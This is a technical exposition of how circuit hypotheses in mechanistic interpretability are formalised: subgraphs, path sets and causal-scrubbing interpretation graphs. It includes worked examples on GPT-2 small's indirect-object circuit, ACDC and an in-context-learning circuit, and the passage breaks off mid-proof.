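# Formal representations of circuit hypotheses in mechanistic interpretability

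## Computational graphs, circuits and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs, how those parts connect, and what they compute. Researchers usually explain a network in terms of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase or closing a quotation mark. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that certain parts, connected in a certain way, produce a certain behaviour. Researchers can state such a claim in prose or an annotated diagram, but two readers may then disagree about what it rules out. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that the field judged its interpretations by ad hoc methods. It proposed writing hypotheses in a form from which a test follows mechanically. Several such forms are now in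 use, and all of them begin by describing the network as a graph.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a score for every possible next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

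No component overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it to a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this sum the residual stream, and described components as reading from it and writing to it. Write h₀ for the vectors of the input tokens. The first layer, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, does this:

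h₁′ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀)

h₁ = h₁′ + MLP₁(h₁′)

The second layer does the same to h₁, and substituting gives

h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀) + MLP₁(h₁′) + Attn₂(h₁) + MLP₂(h₂′).

The input to any component is therefore the token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components. The output of an attention layer is also a sum, with one term per head. Elhage and colleagues show that the standard description, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, is equivalent to running each head independently and adding the outputs, so each head can have its own node.

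A computational graph records these dependencies. It is a directed graph without cycles, in which nodes are computations and edges carry one node's output to another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for sums. If the network computes f(a + b), the graph has an edge from a to f and another from b to f. Under this rule, the graph of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019, has 11,611 edges. Every head receives an edge from the input and from each component in earlier layers, every MLP receives those and also edges from the heads of its own layer, and the output receives an edge from everything. A head uses its input as queries and keys, which together determine the positions it reads from, and as values, which determine what it carries over. Drawing separate edges for these three uses raises the count to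 32,491. This is the graph of roughly 32,000 edges that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched automatically in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Real transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the vector each time a component reads it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual way to handle this, which is to count the normalisation as part of the component that reads. The graph then stays exact, even though the normalisation depends on the whole sum. Without normalisation, each edge would amount to a fixed matrix, the product of one component's output matrix and the next one's input matrix. Normalisation multiplies that matrix by a factor that varies with the input.

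### Two layers, four paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a two-layer network as their running example:

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x), where A(x) = f₀(x) + x.

Here f₀ and f₁ are the layers and A is the residual stream between them. To draw the graph, start from the input X. One edge goes from X to f₀, and another goes around f₀ to the addition A, where f₀'s output also arrives. From A one edge goes to f₁, and another goes around f₁ to the final addition Y, where f₁'s output arrives. That makes five nodes and six edges. A path from X to Y either enters or skips each layer, so there are four:

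- X → A → Y
- X → f₀ → A → Y
- X → A → f₁ → Y
- X → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y

Each further layer of this kind doubles the number of paths, as Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) pointed out for image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. A model with n such layers therefore has 2ⁿ paths, which is far too many to list for a real model.

The four paths share parts. Both f₁ and Y take their input from A, so a change to X that alters what reaches one also alters what reaches the other. Tree unrolling removes the sharing: wherever several nodes use the output of one node, each user gets its own copy of that node and of everything upstream of it. In this network A has two users and needs two copies, each with its own f₀. Inside each copy, X has two users, so it splits again. The result has four copies of the input, one for each path:

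G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

If all four equal the same x, the right-hand side becomes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, which is G(x). If one of them is changed, only one path carries the difference. For example, suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², the reference input (the one under study) is 1, and the counterfactual input (the one that supplies substitute values) is 3.

| Copies set to 3 | Path or paths affected | Calculation | Output |
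|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| x₀ | X → A → Y | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 3 | 14 |
| x₁ | X → f₀ → A → Y | (2 + 1)² + 6 + 1 | 16 |
| x₂ | X → A → f₁ → Y | (2 + 3)² + 2 + 1 | 28 |
| x₃ | X → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y | (6 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 52 |
| all four | all | (6 + 3)² + 6 + 3 | 90 |

The separate changes add 2, 4, 16 and 40 to the output, for a total of 62, but changing everything at once adds 78. The other 16 comes from f₁, which squares the sum of the values from two paths. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that, for small changes on two edges into the same component, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by a term that depends on both changes and on the curvature of the computation downstream. So although we can intervene on each path in an unrolled network separately, the paths generally don't make separate contributions to the output. The contributions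 do add up in some simple cases. For example, Elhage and colleagues expand a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs into a sum with one term per path, and every term is linear once the attention patterns are fixed.

How much the interaction matters in practice is an empirical question. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer image classifier. Each deletion removes half the network's paths, but for most blocks accuracy did not noticeably fall. In a network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. They concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another. The algebra does not guarantee this independence. In the numerical example, deleting f₀ leaves the path X → A → f₁ → Y intact, but f₁'s output on the input 1 falls from 9 to 1.

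### One function, many graphs

Another correct drawing follows the rule that Chen and colleagues use, which removes A as a node. X then connects directly to f₀, f₁ and Y; f₀ connects to f₁ and Y; and f₁ connects to Y. The graph still has six edges and four paths, and the function is the same.

Suppose a researcher suspects that f₁ does not use f₀'s output. In a transformer, this happens when an attention layer reads from directions of the residual stream that the earlier layer does not write to. In the graph without A, this hypothesis is about a single edge, f₀ → f₁. In the graph with A, no single edge represents it, because every edge on the path X → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y also belongs to a path that the researcher wants to keep. A graph that shows G(x) = 9x² + 3x as one node cannot express the hypothesis at all.

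The choice of graph is therefore part of the hypothesis, because it determines, before any experiment, which claims can be made. Conmy and colleagues note that the edges must be faithful to the model's computation, but that this requirement does not fully determine them. For example, the edges between distant layers come from the algebra of the running sum, whereas the program that runs the model only keeps a total. The choice of edges also defines which effects count as direct and which as indirect. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) likewise make the meaning of a node depend on both the architecture and the level of detail that the user picks.

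That level can be whole heads and MLPs, single neurons, or a separate node for each token position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express an activation as a combination of a few recurring directions. A researcher can also split an activation into two pieces that sum to it, such as the part within a chosen subspace and the remainder, and make a claim about only one of them.

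A finer graph allows more specific claims but takes more computation to search. Tan and colleagues note that a neuron-level graph can have billions of edges even for a relatively small language model. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives a much smaller example, a transformer with two attention blocks. Its coarse graph has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges, because each successive component that reads the residual stream can receive one more earlier output. If the graph instead treats the query and key computations as nodes and separates the terms that each attention block passes on, it has 23 edges.

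Graphs can differ and still be equally faithful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that this is the case when the coordinates inside a node change and the functions around it change to match, or when a graph gains a variable that has no influence on the output. Other differences do affect results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists the definition of the graph among the things that discovered circuits vary with. If two papers report different circuits for the same behaviour, the first thing to compare is the graphs they started from.

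### Behaviour on a dataset, and three ablations

A circuit is meant to explain a particular behaviour, so the behaviour needs a definition too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by input-output pairs on a specific dataset, which makes the dataset part of the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues describe a typical case, with a set of prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and a measure, which is the probability GPT-2 small assigns to endings above 17 minus the probability it assigns to the rest. A circuit that explains this difference on these prompts may not explain how the model compares numbers elsewhere. Redwood Research formally defines a behaviour as the average of a function over a dataset. The function can include the model, the correct answers and a loss (a score for how wrong the model is), so "this model has low loss on this text" also counts as a behaviour.

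Researchers test whether a part of the network matters for a behaviour by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the value it outputs on a given input) with a value that carries no information about that input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input from the dataset. Suppose the dataset for G is {1, 2, 3}, on which f₁ outputs 9, 36 and 81, with average 42. On the input 1, where the intact network outputs 12, zero ablation of f₁ gives 3, mean ablation gives 45, and resampling from the input 3 gives 84. Researchers disagree about which of these substitutes best expresses the claim that a part does not matter.

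Resampling a node means replacing its activation with its value on another input. In the unrolled network, this is the same as replacing every copy of the input upstream of that node with that other input. These copies are x₂ and x₃ for f₁, and x₁ and x₃ for f₀.

The measure must be chosen as carefully as the substitute. On the inputs {1, 2, 3}, the intact network outputs 12, 42 and 90, and under mean ablation of f₁ it outputs 45, 48 and 51. Both sets average 48, so anyone who defined the behaviour as the average output would conclude that f₁ contributes only a constant. But when the outputs are compared input by input, the mean absolute difference is 26.

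### Three ways to write the claim

The most common form of circuit hypothesis is a subgraph, specified as a list of nodes or edges, with the claim that the rest of the graph does not matter for the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues test such a hypothesis by running the model on a reference input while overwriting every edge outside the subgraph with its value on a counterfactual input. They then compare the resulting predictions with those of the full model. Other researchers set the excluded parts to zero or to their mean values.

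It matters whether the list contains nodes or edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node where a selected edge starts. In the graph of G without A, for example, a subgraph might include f₀ → Y but leave out f₀ → f₁. Source-level evaluation puts f₀ → f₁ back, so it cannot test whether this edge is idle.

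A hypothesis can instead be a set of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues unroll the graph, give the reference input to the copies on the paths claimed to be important, and give the same counterfactual input to all the other copies. They call this path patching. Testing the suspicion about f₁ this way means changing only x₃. As the table shows, the output then moves from 12 to 52, so the suspicion is false for these two layers. The result does not depend on how the network is drawn, because both drawings unroll into the same tree.

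The form that Redwood Research introduced adds an interpretation graph, usually much smaller than the network's own graph, whose nodes compute things a person can name. A correspondence assigns each of its nodes to a different node of the network, and every edge of the interpretation graph must have a counterpart between the matching nodes. The hypothesis treats unmatched network nodes as unimportant and claims that each matched node's activation represents the value of the corresponding interpretation node. Suppose the interpretation graph contains the node "is x greater than 1?" and the correspondence assigns it to f₀. The inputs 2 and 3 have the same answer, so if the hypothesis is right, f₀'s activation on 3 should work equally well when the network runs on 2. But the substitution changes the output from 42 to (6 + 2)² + 6 + 2 = 72, because the later computation depends on more than a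 yes or no from f₀.

A subgraph containing f₀ would not have been rejected, because f₀ does matter; the mistake was in the description of what f₀ computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) divide a mechanistic explanation into what the algorithm is and where in the network it is located. Some researchers find the location first and then interpret it, while others start from a candidate algorithm and look for where the network might implement it. Subgraphs and sets of paths specify only the location. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this localization and explicitly set aside what the parts compute, while Conmy and colleagues leave that question until after the search. An interpretation graph specifies both the algorithm and its location, so it can be wrong in more ways.

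Even an interpretation graph does not fully specify what each part of the network represents, because it is matched to the network node by node, with no translation from a value such as "yes" to a particular activation. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research developed to test these hypotheses, checks the weaker claim that inputs with the same value at an interpretation node are interchangeable at the corresponding network node. Its inventors thought this was enough for the hypotheses they cared about, though not enough to rule out every incorrect one.

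## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small: a hypothesis written as a subgraph

The standard example of a hypothesis written as a subgraph comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which has already appeared twice. They generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the indirect object minus its raw score for the subject, averaged over the dataset. The intact model averages 3.56 and scores the indirect object higher than the subject 99.3% of the time.

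### Twenty-six heads

A simple algorithm solves the task. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues looked for this algorithm in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the output, using path patching to find which heads directly influenced the parts they had already found. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

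| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", read from the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to signal the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pass the signal on, so that the name movers avoid "John" |
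| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, read from "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they read from |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

Each node in the hypothesis is one head at one token position, and the circuit includes 1.1% of all such pairs. Under the hypothesis, the other pairs do not matter for the logit difference. Wang and colleagues tested this by mean-ablating all of them at once. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names. In the original dataset, every sentence repeats a name, so averages over it would have preserved information about the repetition, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They also averaged within each template to keep the grammatical information at each position.

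They left the MLPs running throughout, so "everything else" means every other attention head. This is a large exemption, because although removing any single MLP after the first does little harm, removing all of those lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name.

### Three criteria and the scores

Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, and F(C) for the average logit difference when only the nodes in C keep their own activations. C \ K is the circuit without the nodes in a set K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

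- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every K ⊆ C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every node v in C there is some K ⊆ C \ {v} for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

On faithfulness the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when any set K of the circuit's nodes is removed from both. The backup heads show why this is a separate requirement. Removing all three name movers from the model lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backups compensate. A circuit without backups could match the intact model but fail when the name movers are removed. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small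 differences between the circuit and the model. However, a greedy search, which built K one node at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, since the definition covers every subset. One of the sets found by the search combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and Wang and colleagues could not say what these heads had in common.

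The circuit did better on minimality, although that test was easier to pass. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scores 0.24, and restoring one of them, head 10 in layer 8, raises the score to 1.01. For two of the backup heads, the largest change shown was from 0.41 to 0.45, a difference of about 1% of the model's score. Every head changed the score by at least that much, but the researchers could choose a different K for each head to maximize its effect.

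They also scored a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the 26-head circuit did. The larger circuit did better only on the completeness test with random subsets and whole classes of heads, and both circuits did badly under the greedy search. The 26-head circuit later failed all three strict statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024).

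### From nodes to edges

Wang and colleagues' diagram has arrows between classes of heads, but their test keeps or removes whole heads, and keeping two heads keeps every connection between them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out this mismatch between specifying a circuit by edges and testing it by nodes. The 87% therefore supports the claim that the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, together with the rest of the circuit, nearly suffice. It is not evidence that the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries, as the diagram shows, rather than by writing directly to the output. An edge claim can separate these routes, because testing it means sending the S-inhibition heads' real output to the name movers' queries and a substitute everywhere else that output is read.

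Conmy and colleagues turned the diagram into such a claim. Where an arrow linked two classes of heads, they connected every head in the first class to every head in the second, which gave 1,041 edges. On sentences from a single template, this circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

Results for the two kinds of claim can differ by more than this. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had found eight heads by hand in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The intact model's logit difference was 0.48. When Conmy and colleagues kept those heads with all 464 of their connections, it was −0.62. When they kept only the 37 connections that the original analysis had identified as most important, it fell to −1.6. Heimersheim and Janiak had not been able to run the second test because they had no software for editing individual edges.

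Conmy and colleagues also automated the search, with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It scores a subgraph H of the full graph G by the KL divergence D(G‖H), which measures how far H's predicted probabilities are from G's and is zero only if they are identical. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a graph, a set of reference inputs with a counterfactual input for each, and a threshold τ. Start with H equal to the whole graph.
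2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Overwrite the edge with its value on the counterfactual input and run the model.
4. If D(G‖H) rises by less than τ, leave the edge overwritten for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. After the last node, return the edges that remain.

Each decision ACDC makes depends on what it has already removed, so the visiting order can change the result. When either of two inputs would be enough, ACDC removes the first one it tries.

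On 50 indirect object sentences, an eight-minute ACDC run returned a subgraph with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. It contained neither of the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered both, but the resulting subgraph had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. On the year-comparison prompts described earlier, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

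Wang and colleagues used a separate node for each token position, but when ACDC moved to edges, most of its runs merged the positions to save time. In the documentation model, one head does different jobs at two positions, which the merged graph cannot show. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) restored the separate positions, and on year comparisons it reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

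Newer methods have replaced both the hand search of 2022 and ACDC. They mostly use gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges together, whereas ACDC tests edges one by one. The three criteria are still in use, though their names now often refer to easier tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues (June 2026) test completeness by keeping only the edges outside the circuit and checking that accuracy falls to nearly zero. For minimality, they report the fraction of edges in the circuit. Neither test requires a search over subsets, but a small circuit can still contain edges that do nothing. They also add a control that the 2022 study lacked, comparing each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all of its random sets.

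### The same criteria on a larger model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies the criteria to Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and ends with a sentence for the model to label. The paper measures the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

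Gao and Gao's hypothesis is again a set of heads with roles. Some heads record, at each label, what kind of sentence came before it. At the end of the prompt, "readers" find the labels whose sentences match the new one and copy them, while "brakes" make the model less likely to output the most recent label. To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept 79 named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the last position of the prompt, while all earlier positions ran normally. The test therefore covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

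They then added 110 heads that had mattered when the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", for a total of 189. The margins below are for resampling ablation.

| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, labels "foo" and "bar" | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about that size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
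| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of that size | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao report that keeping the 79 heads preserves about 60% of the margin. The figure is 49% or 59% in the table, depending on the labels, and 60% or 77% with mean ablation. Random sets do no better than keeping no heads, so the result depends on which heads are kept.

The results depended heavily on the substitute values. With averages taken over ordinary text, no set of heads preserved any of the margin, and the test could not distinguish the named heads from random ones. In an early version, the resampled values came from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels, so they still carried information about the answer. The 79 heads then appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 on the "foo" and "bar" prompts, but fell 0.28 short of it after the correction.

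Their completeness test also differs from the original. They chose each group of heads on one sample of prompts and tested its effect on a fresh sample. Removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads barely changed it. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. These results show that the groups do what Gao and Gao say on new prompts, but not that the circuit and the model respond the same way when heads are removed.

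As for minimality, no single reader or brake is necessary, and removing any one lowers the margin by at most 0.14. Gao and Gao explain this by noting that no head directly contributes more than 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. They did not run the conditional test from 2022, which can show that a head matters once others have been removed.

### A circuit that beats its model

The 189 heads alone produce more than twice the intact model's margin. This is a problem for the circuit as an explanation of the model, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's behavior, including the size of its margin.

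The 189 heads miss the model's margin by 0.89 on one kind of label and 1.26 on the other, while the random sets miss it by 0.64 and 0.98. Under the original 2022 definition, a random set that can barely do the task is therefore more faithful than the heads that do it best. Reporting the share of performance recovered avoids this result, but it gives 262% and 211%, and the share of performance explained cannot exceed 100%.

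The excess comes from the heads that the circuit leaves out. Gao and Gao found that the remaining heads in the later layers also reduce the margin on balance, so removing them increases it. They call the circuit complete within those layers, in the sense that it contains everything needed for the answer. But the intact model's margin includes the effect of the omitted heads. The circuit cannot be complete in the original sense either, because the completeness formula reduces to the faithfulness gap when K is empty.

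The indirect object circuit showed this effect on a smaller scale. Without its two negative name movers, it scores 4.07, above the model's 3.56. This probably also explains the good score of the 13-head circuit, which lacks some heads that raise the logit difference and some that lower it, since the two omissions can cancel in an average. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a more extreme case, a circuit for temporarily ambiguous sentences with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 means a match with the model. The score moved back towards 1 as the researchers added more features to the circuit.

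Automated search makes the problem worse if it optimizes for performance. When Conmy and colleagues searched for subgraphs with a high logit difference on the indirect object task, some of the subgraphs they found scored above 15, and ACDC never recovered the negative name movers at any threshold. Partly for this reason, they preferred KL divergence, which counts any departure from the model's predictions as an error, in either direction. Checking whether the circuit and the model predict the same next word, as *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* also does, would not detect the overshoot, because an overconfident circuit still predicts the right word.

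Some problems remain even with a better measure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits using one wording of the indirect object prompts and tested them on others. The circuits' faithfulness changed with the wording. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a worse circuit can score higher on faithfulness than a better one, even when the two are the same size and come from the same method.

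### What the heads compute

A subgraph specifies only where the computation happens, so none of these scores depends on the roles in the first table. Swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the duplicate token heads would leave the scores on all three criteria unchanged. Conmy and colleagues note that, in the terms of causal scrubbing, such a hypothesis never treats two inputs as interchangeable at a node inside the circuit.

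Wang and colleagues had to support the roles with other experiments. To check that the name movers copy names, they passed the model's early representation of a name through each head's output weights and looked at which words' scores rose most. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also expected a model that detects repeated names to make more mistakes when both names repeat. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the share of cases in which the model scored "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%.

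Stating the role of the S-inhibition heads adds information that a list of nodes or edges cannot record. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads pass on where the repeated name first occurred. When they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had the same arrangement but different names, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they instead used sentences that kept the repeated name but swapped the positions of the two names in the first clause, it fell to −0.99. So the heads convey mostly the position, but also something about the name itself.

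## The parenthesis checker: a hypothesis written as a second graph

In causal scrubbing, the role a hypothesis assigns to each part affects its score. Redwood Research designed the test to replace activations both inside and outside the circuit, wherever the stated roles imply that doing so is harmless. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the test therefore intervenes on every connection in the network. One of the first models tested this way was a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

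### Two graphs and a map

As before, the behaviour to explain is the average of a function f over a dataset D. A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the network, including the loss. It must give the same result as f on every possible input.
- I is the interpretation graph.
- c is the correspondence, an injective map from the nodes of I to the nodes of G that preserves edges.

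Both graphs have a single input node and a single output node, and c matches the two input nodes to each other and the two output nodes to each other. The matched nodes of G therefore form a subgraph with the same shape as I, made up of complete paths from input to output. So every hypothesis of this kind contains a subgraph hypothesis.

The interpretation graph can describe a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer. The hypothesis then predicts that the network makes the same mistakes.

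### Two kinds of replacement

Redwood Research explains the test with a toy network. Each input consists of three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a label that is true or false. Nodes A and B each take all three numbers as input. Node D takes A, B and a further node C, and the output is the loss from comparing D with the label. According to the hypothesis, A represents A′ = "z₁ is greater than 3", B represents B′ = "z₂ is greater than 3", and D represents D′ = "A′ or B′", while C and z₃ do not matter.

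The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both labeled true. Since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, A′ is true for both inputs. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) should work equally well when the network runs on (5, 6, 7). The same goes for D, because D′ is also true for both. The hypothesis does not justify this swap at B, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

The other kind of replacement requires no agreement, so the new values can come from any input in the dataset. It applies to C's activation, to the values of z₂ and z₃ that A reads, and to the values of z₁ and z₃ that B reads. A and B can receive different values for the same variable because the unrolled network gives each its own copy of the input. For example, A can keep its z₁ while B receives a different one. If the hypothesis is right, all of these changes together should leave the behaviour intact.

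### From the output back to the input

The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input x at random from D and start at the output node of I.
2. At a node v of I with input x, find the matching network node c(v). If this is the input node, return x.
3. Otherwise, draw one random input r from D.
4. Go through the parents of c(v). If a parent matches some parent u of v in the interpretation graph, draw a new input x′ at random from all the inputs in D that give u the same value as x does. Then repeat from step 2 at u with x′ to obtain the parent's activation. If the parent has no such match, use its activation on r.
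5. Compute c(v) from these activations and return the result.

The scrubbed expectation is the average output over many reference inputs. If the hypothesis is accurate, this average should be close to the average of f for the intact network.

Here is one possible run on the toy network.

| Input for | Condition on the draw | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Output | None (reference input) | (5, 6, 7) |
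| D | Same D′ as (5, 6, 7), which is true | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | Same A′ as (8, 0, 4), which is true | (4, 1, 9) |
| B | Same B′ as (8, 0, 4), which is false | (7, 2, 5) |
| C | None | (1, 9, 2) |
| z₂ and z₃ at A | None | (2, 6, 0) |
| z₁ and z₃ at B | None | (9, 5, 3) |

A takes its z₁ from (4, 1, 9) and the rest from (2, 6, 0), so it computes on (4, 6, 0). Similarly, B computes on (9, 2, 3) and C on (1, 9, 2). Only the reference input's label remains. Still, A′ is true and B′ is false, so D′ is true, as it was for the reference input.

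B′ was true for the reference input and has become false. This is allowed because, under the hypothesis, the output depends only on D′. The algorithm first replaced the reference input at D with (8, 0, 4), and from there on A and B had to agree with (8, 0, 4) rather than (5, 6, 7).

The algorithm's calls follow the tree of the unrolled network, although it never builds that network. In the two-layer network from the first section, drawn with the node A for the residual stream, the output Y has two parents, f₁ and A, and f₁ also has A as a parent. If I has a counterpart for every node, the algorithm therefore visits A twice, with a separate input each time. Each of these visits leads to X by two routes, through f₀ and around it, so the algorithm visits X four times, once for each of the copies x₀ to x₃. The number of visits grows with the number of paths in the interpretation graph, which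 can be exponential in the graph's size. Unmatched parts of the network take less computation because they run on one input.

Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure as a recursive series of interchange interventions, in which a variable takes the value it has on another input. They note that the procedure uses the interpretation graph only to select those inputs. It never changes a value in the interpretation graph to see whether the network responds the same way.

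### Why unimportant parts share an input

In step 3, the algorithm draws a single input for all the unimportant parents of a node. Suppose two heads in one layer always write opposite values, r and −r, and both are unimportant under the hypothesis. Resampling the layer as one node leaves their sum at zero. But if the graph has a node for each head and the algorithm draws a separate input for each, the sum is usually not zero. The score would then depend on how the graph was drawn, even though the network and the claim were the same. Using a shared input gives the same result for both graphs.

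Redwood Research's second reason was that activations from one input keep their normal correlations, some of which probably matter to the network even if the hypothesis does not mention them. Drawing the activations from separate inputs would destroy these correlations, and researchers would have to add claims about them just to keep the loss from becoming very high.

Unimportant parents of different nodes get separate inputs. In the toy run, A took its z₃ from one input and B from another. Redwood Research considers other arrangements reasonable too, but as tests of slightly different hypotheses. Drawing more inputs independently allows more replacements, which makes the hypothesis more specific. Geiger and colleagues' version of the algorithm draws a separate input for every unimportant parent.

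A hypothesis can also state the arrangement explicitly. The researcher merges a node's unimportant parents, and everything upstream of them, into one node of G, then adds a matching node to I that has only one possible value. This value is the same for every input, so the rule for important nodes allows any replacement at the merged node. After this step, c matches every node of G with a node of I.

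### The maximum-entropy result

Redwood Research proved that the algorithm randomizes the network's inputs as much as the hypothesis allows, in a precise sense. Completing the hypothesis as above and unrolling both graphs gives a tree with n copies of the input. Each run of the algorithm fills these copies with a list of n inputs from the dataset, so the algorithm defines a probability distribution over such lists.

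Under this distribution, the values that arrive at each node of the interpretation tree have the same joint distribution as they would if all n copies were the same input, drawn at random from D. Many distributions over lists satisfy this constraint. By the theorem, the algorithm produces the one with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. In the toy example, the test preserves how often each combination of A′ and B′ reaches D′, but randomizes the exact size of z₁ and its relation to everything else.

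The first part of the proof shows that the algorithm satisfies the constraint. At the output, the input is a random draw from D by construction. Suppose the same is true at some node v, and let u be a parent of v. The algorithm draws a new input that gives u the same value as v's input does, which leaves the overall frequencies unchanged. For example, let D be {1, 2, 3} and let u be "greater than 1". One third of the time the value is false and the new input must be 1. Two thirds of the time it is true, and the new input is 2 or 3 with equal probability. Each number still comes up one third of the time. The new inputs drawn for v's parents also agree with v's input on every value that v receives, so v receives a combination that occurs in the dataset, with the right frequency.

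The second part starts with the values that arrive at the output and works back through the tree one node at a time. Suppose the next node receives the values a and computes b from them, and let z stand for the values on all the other branches reached so far. Because a determines b, the entropy H satisfies

H(a, z) = H(a) + H(b, z) − H(b) − J(a; z | b),

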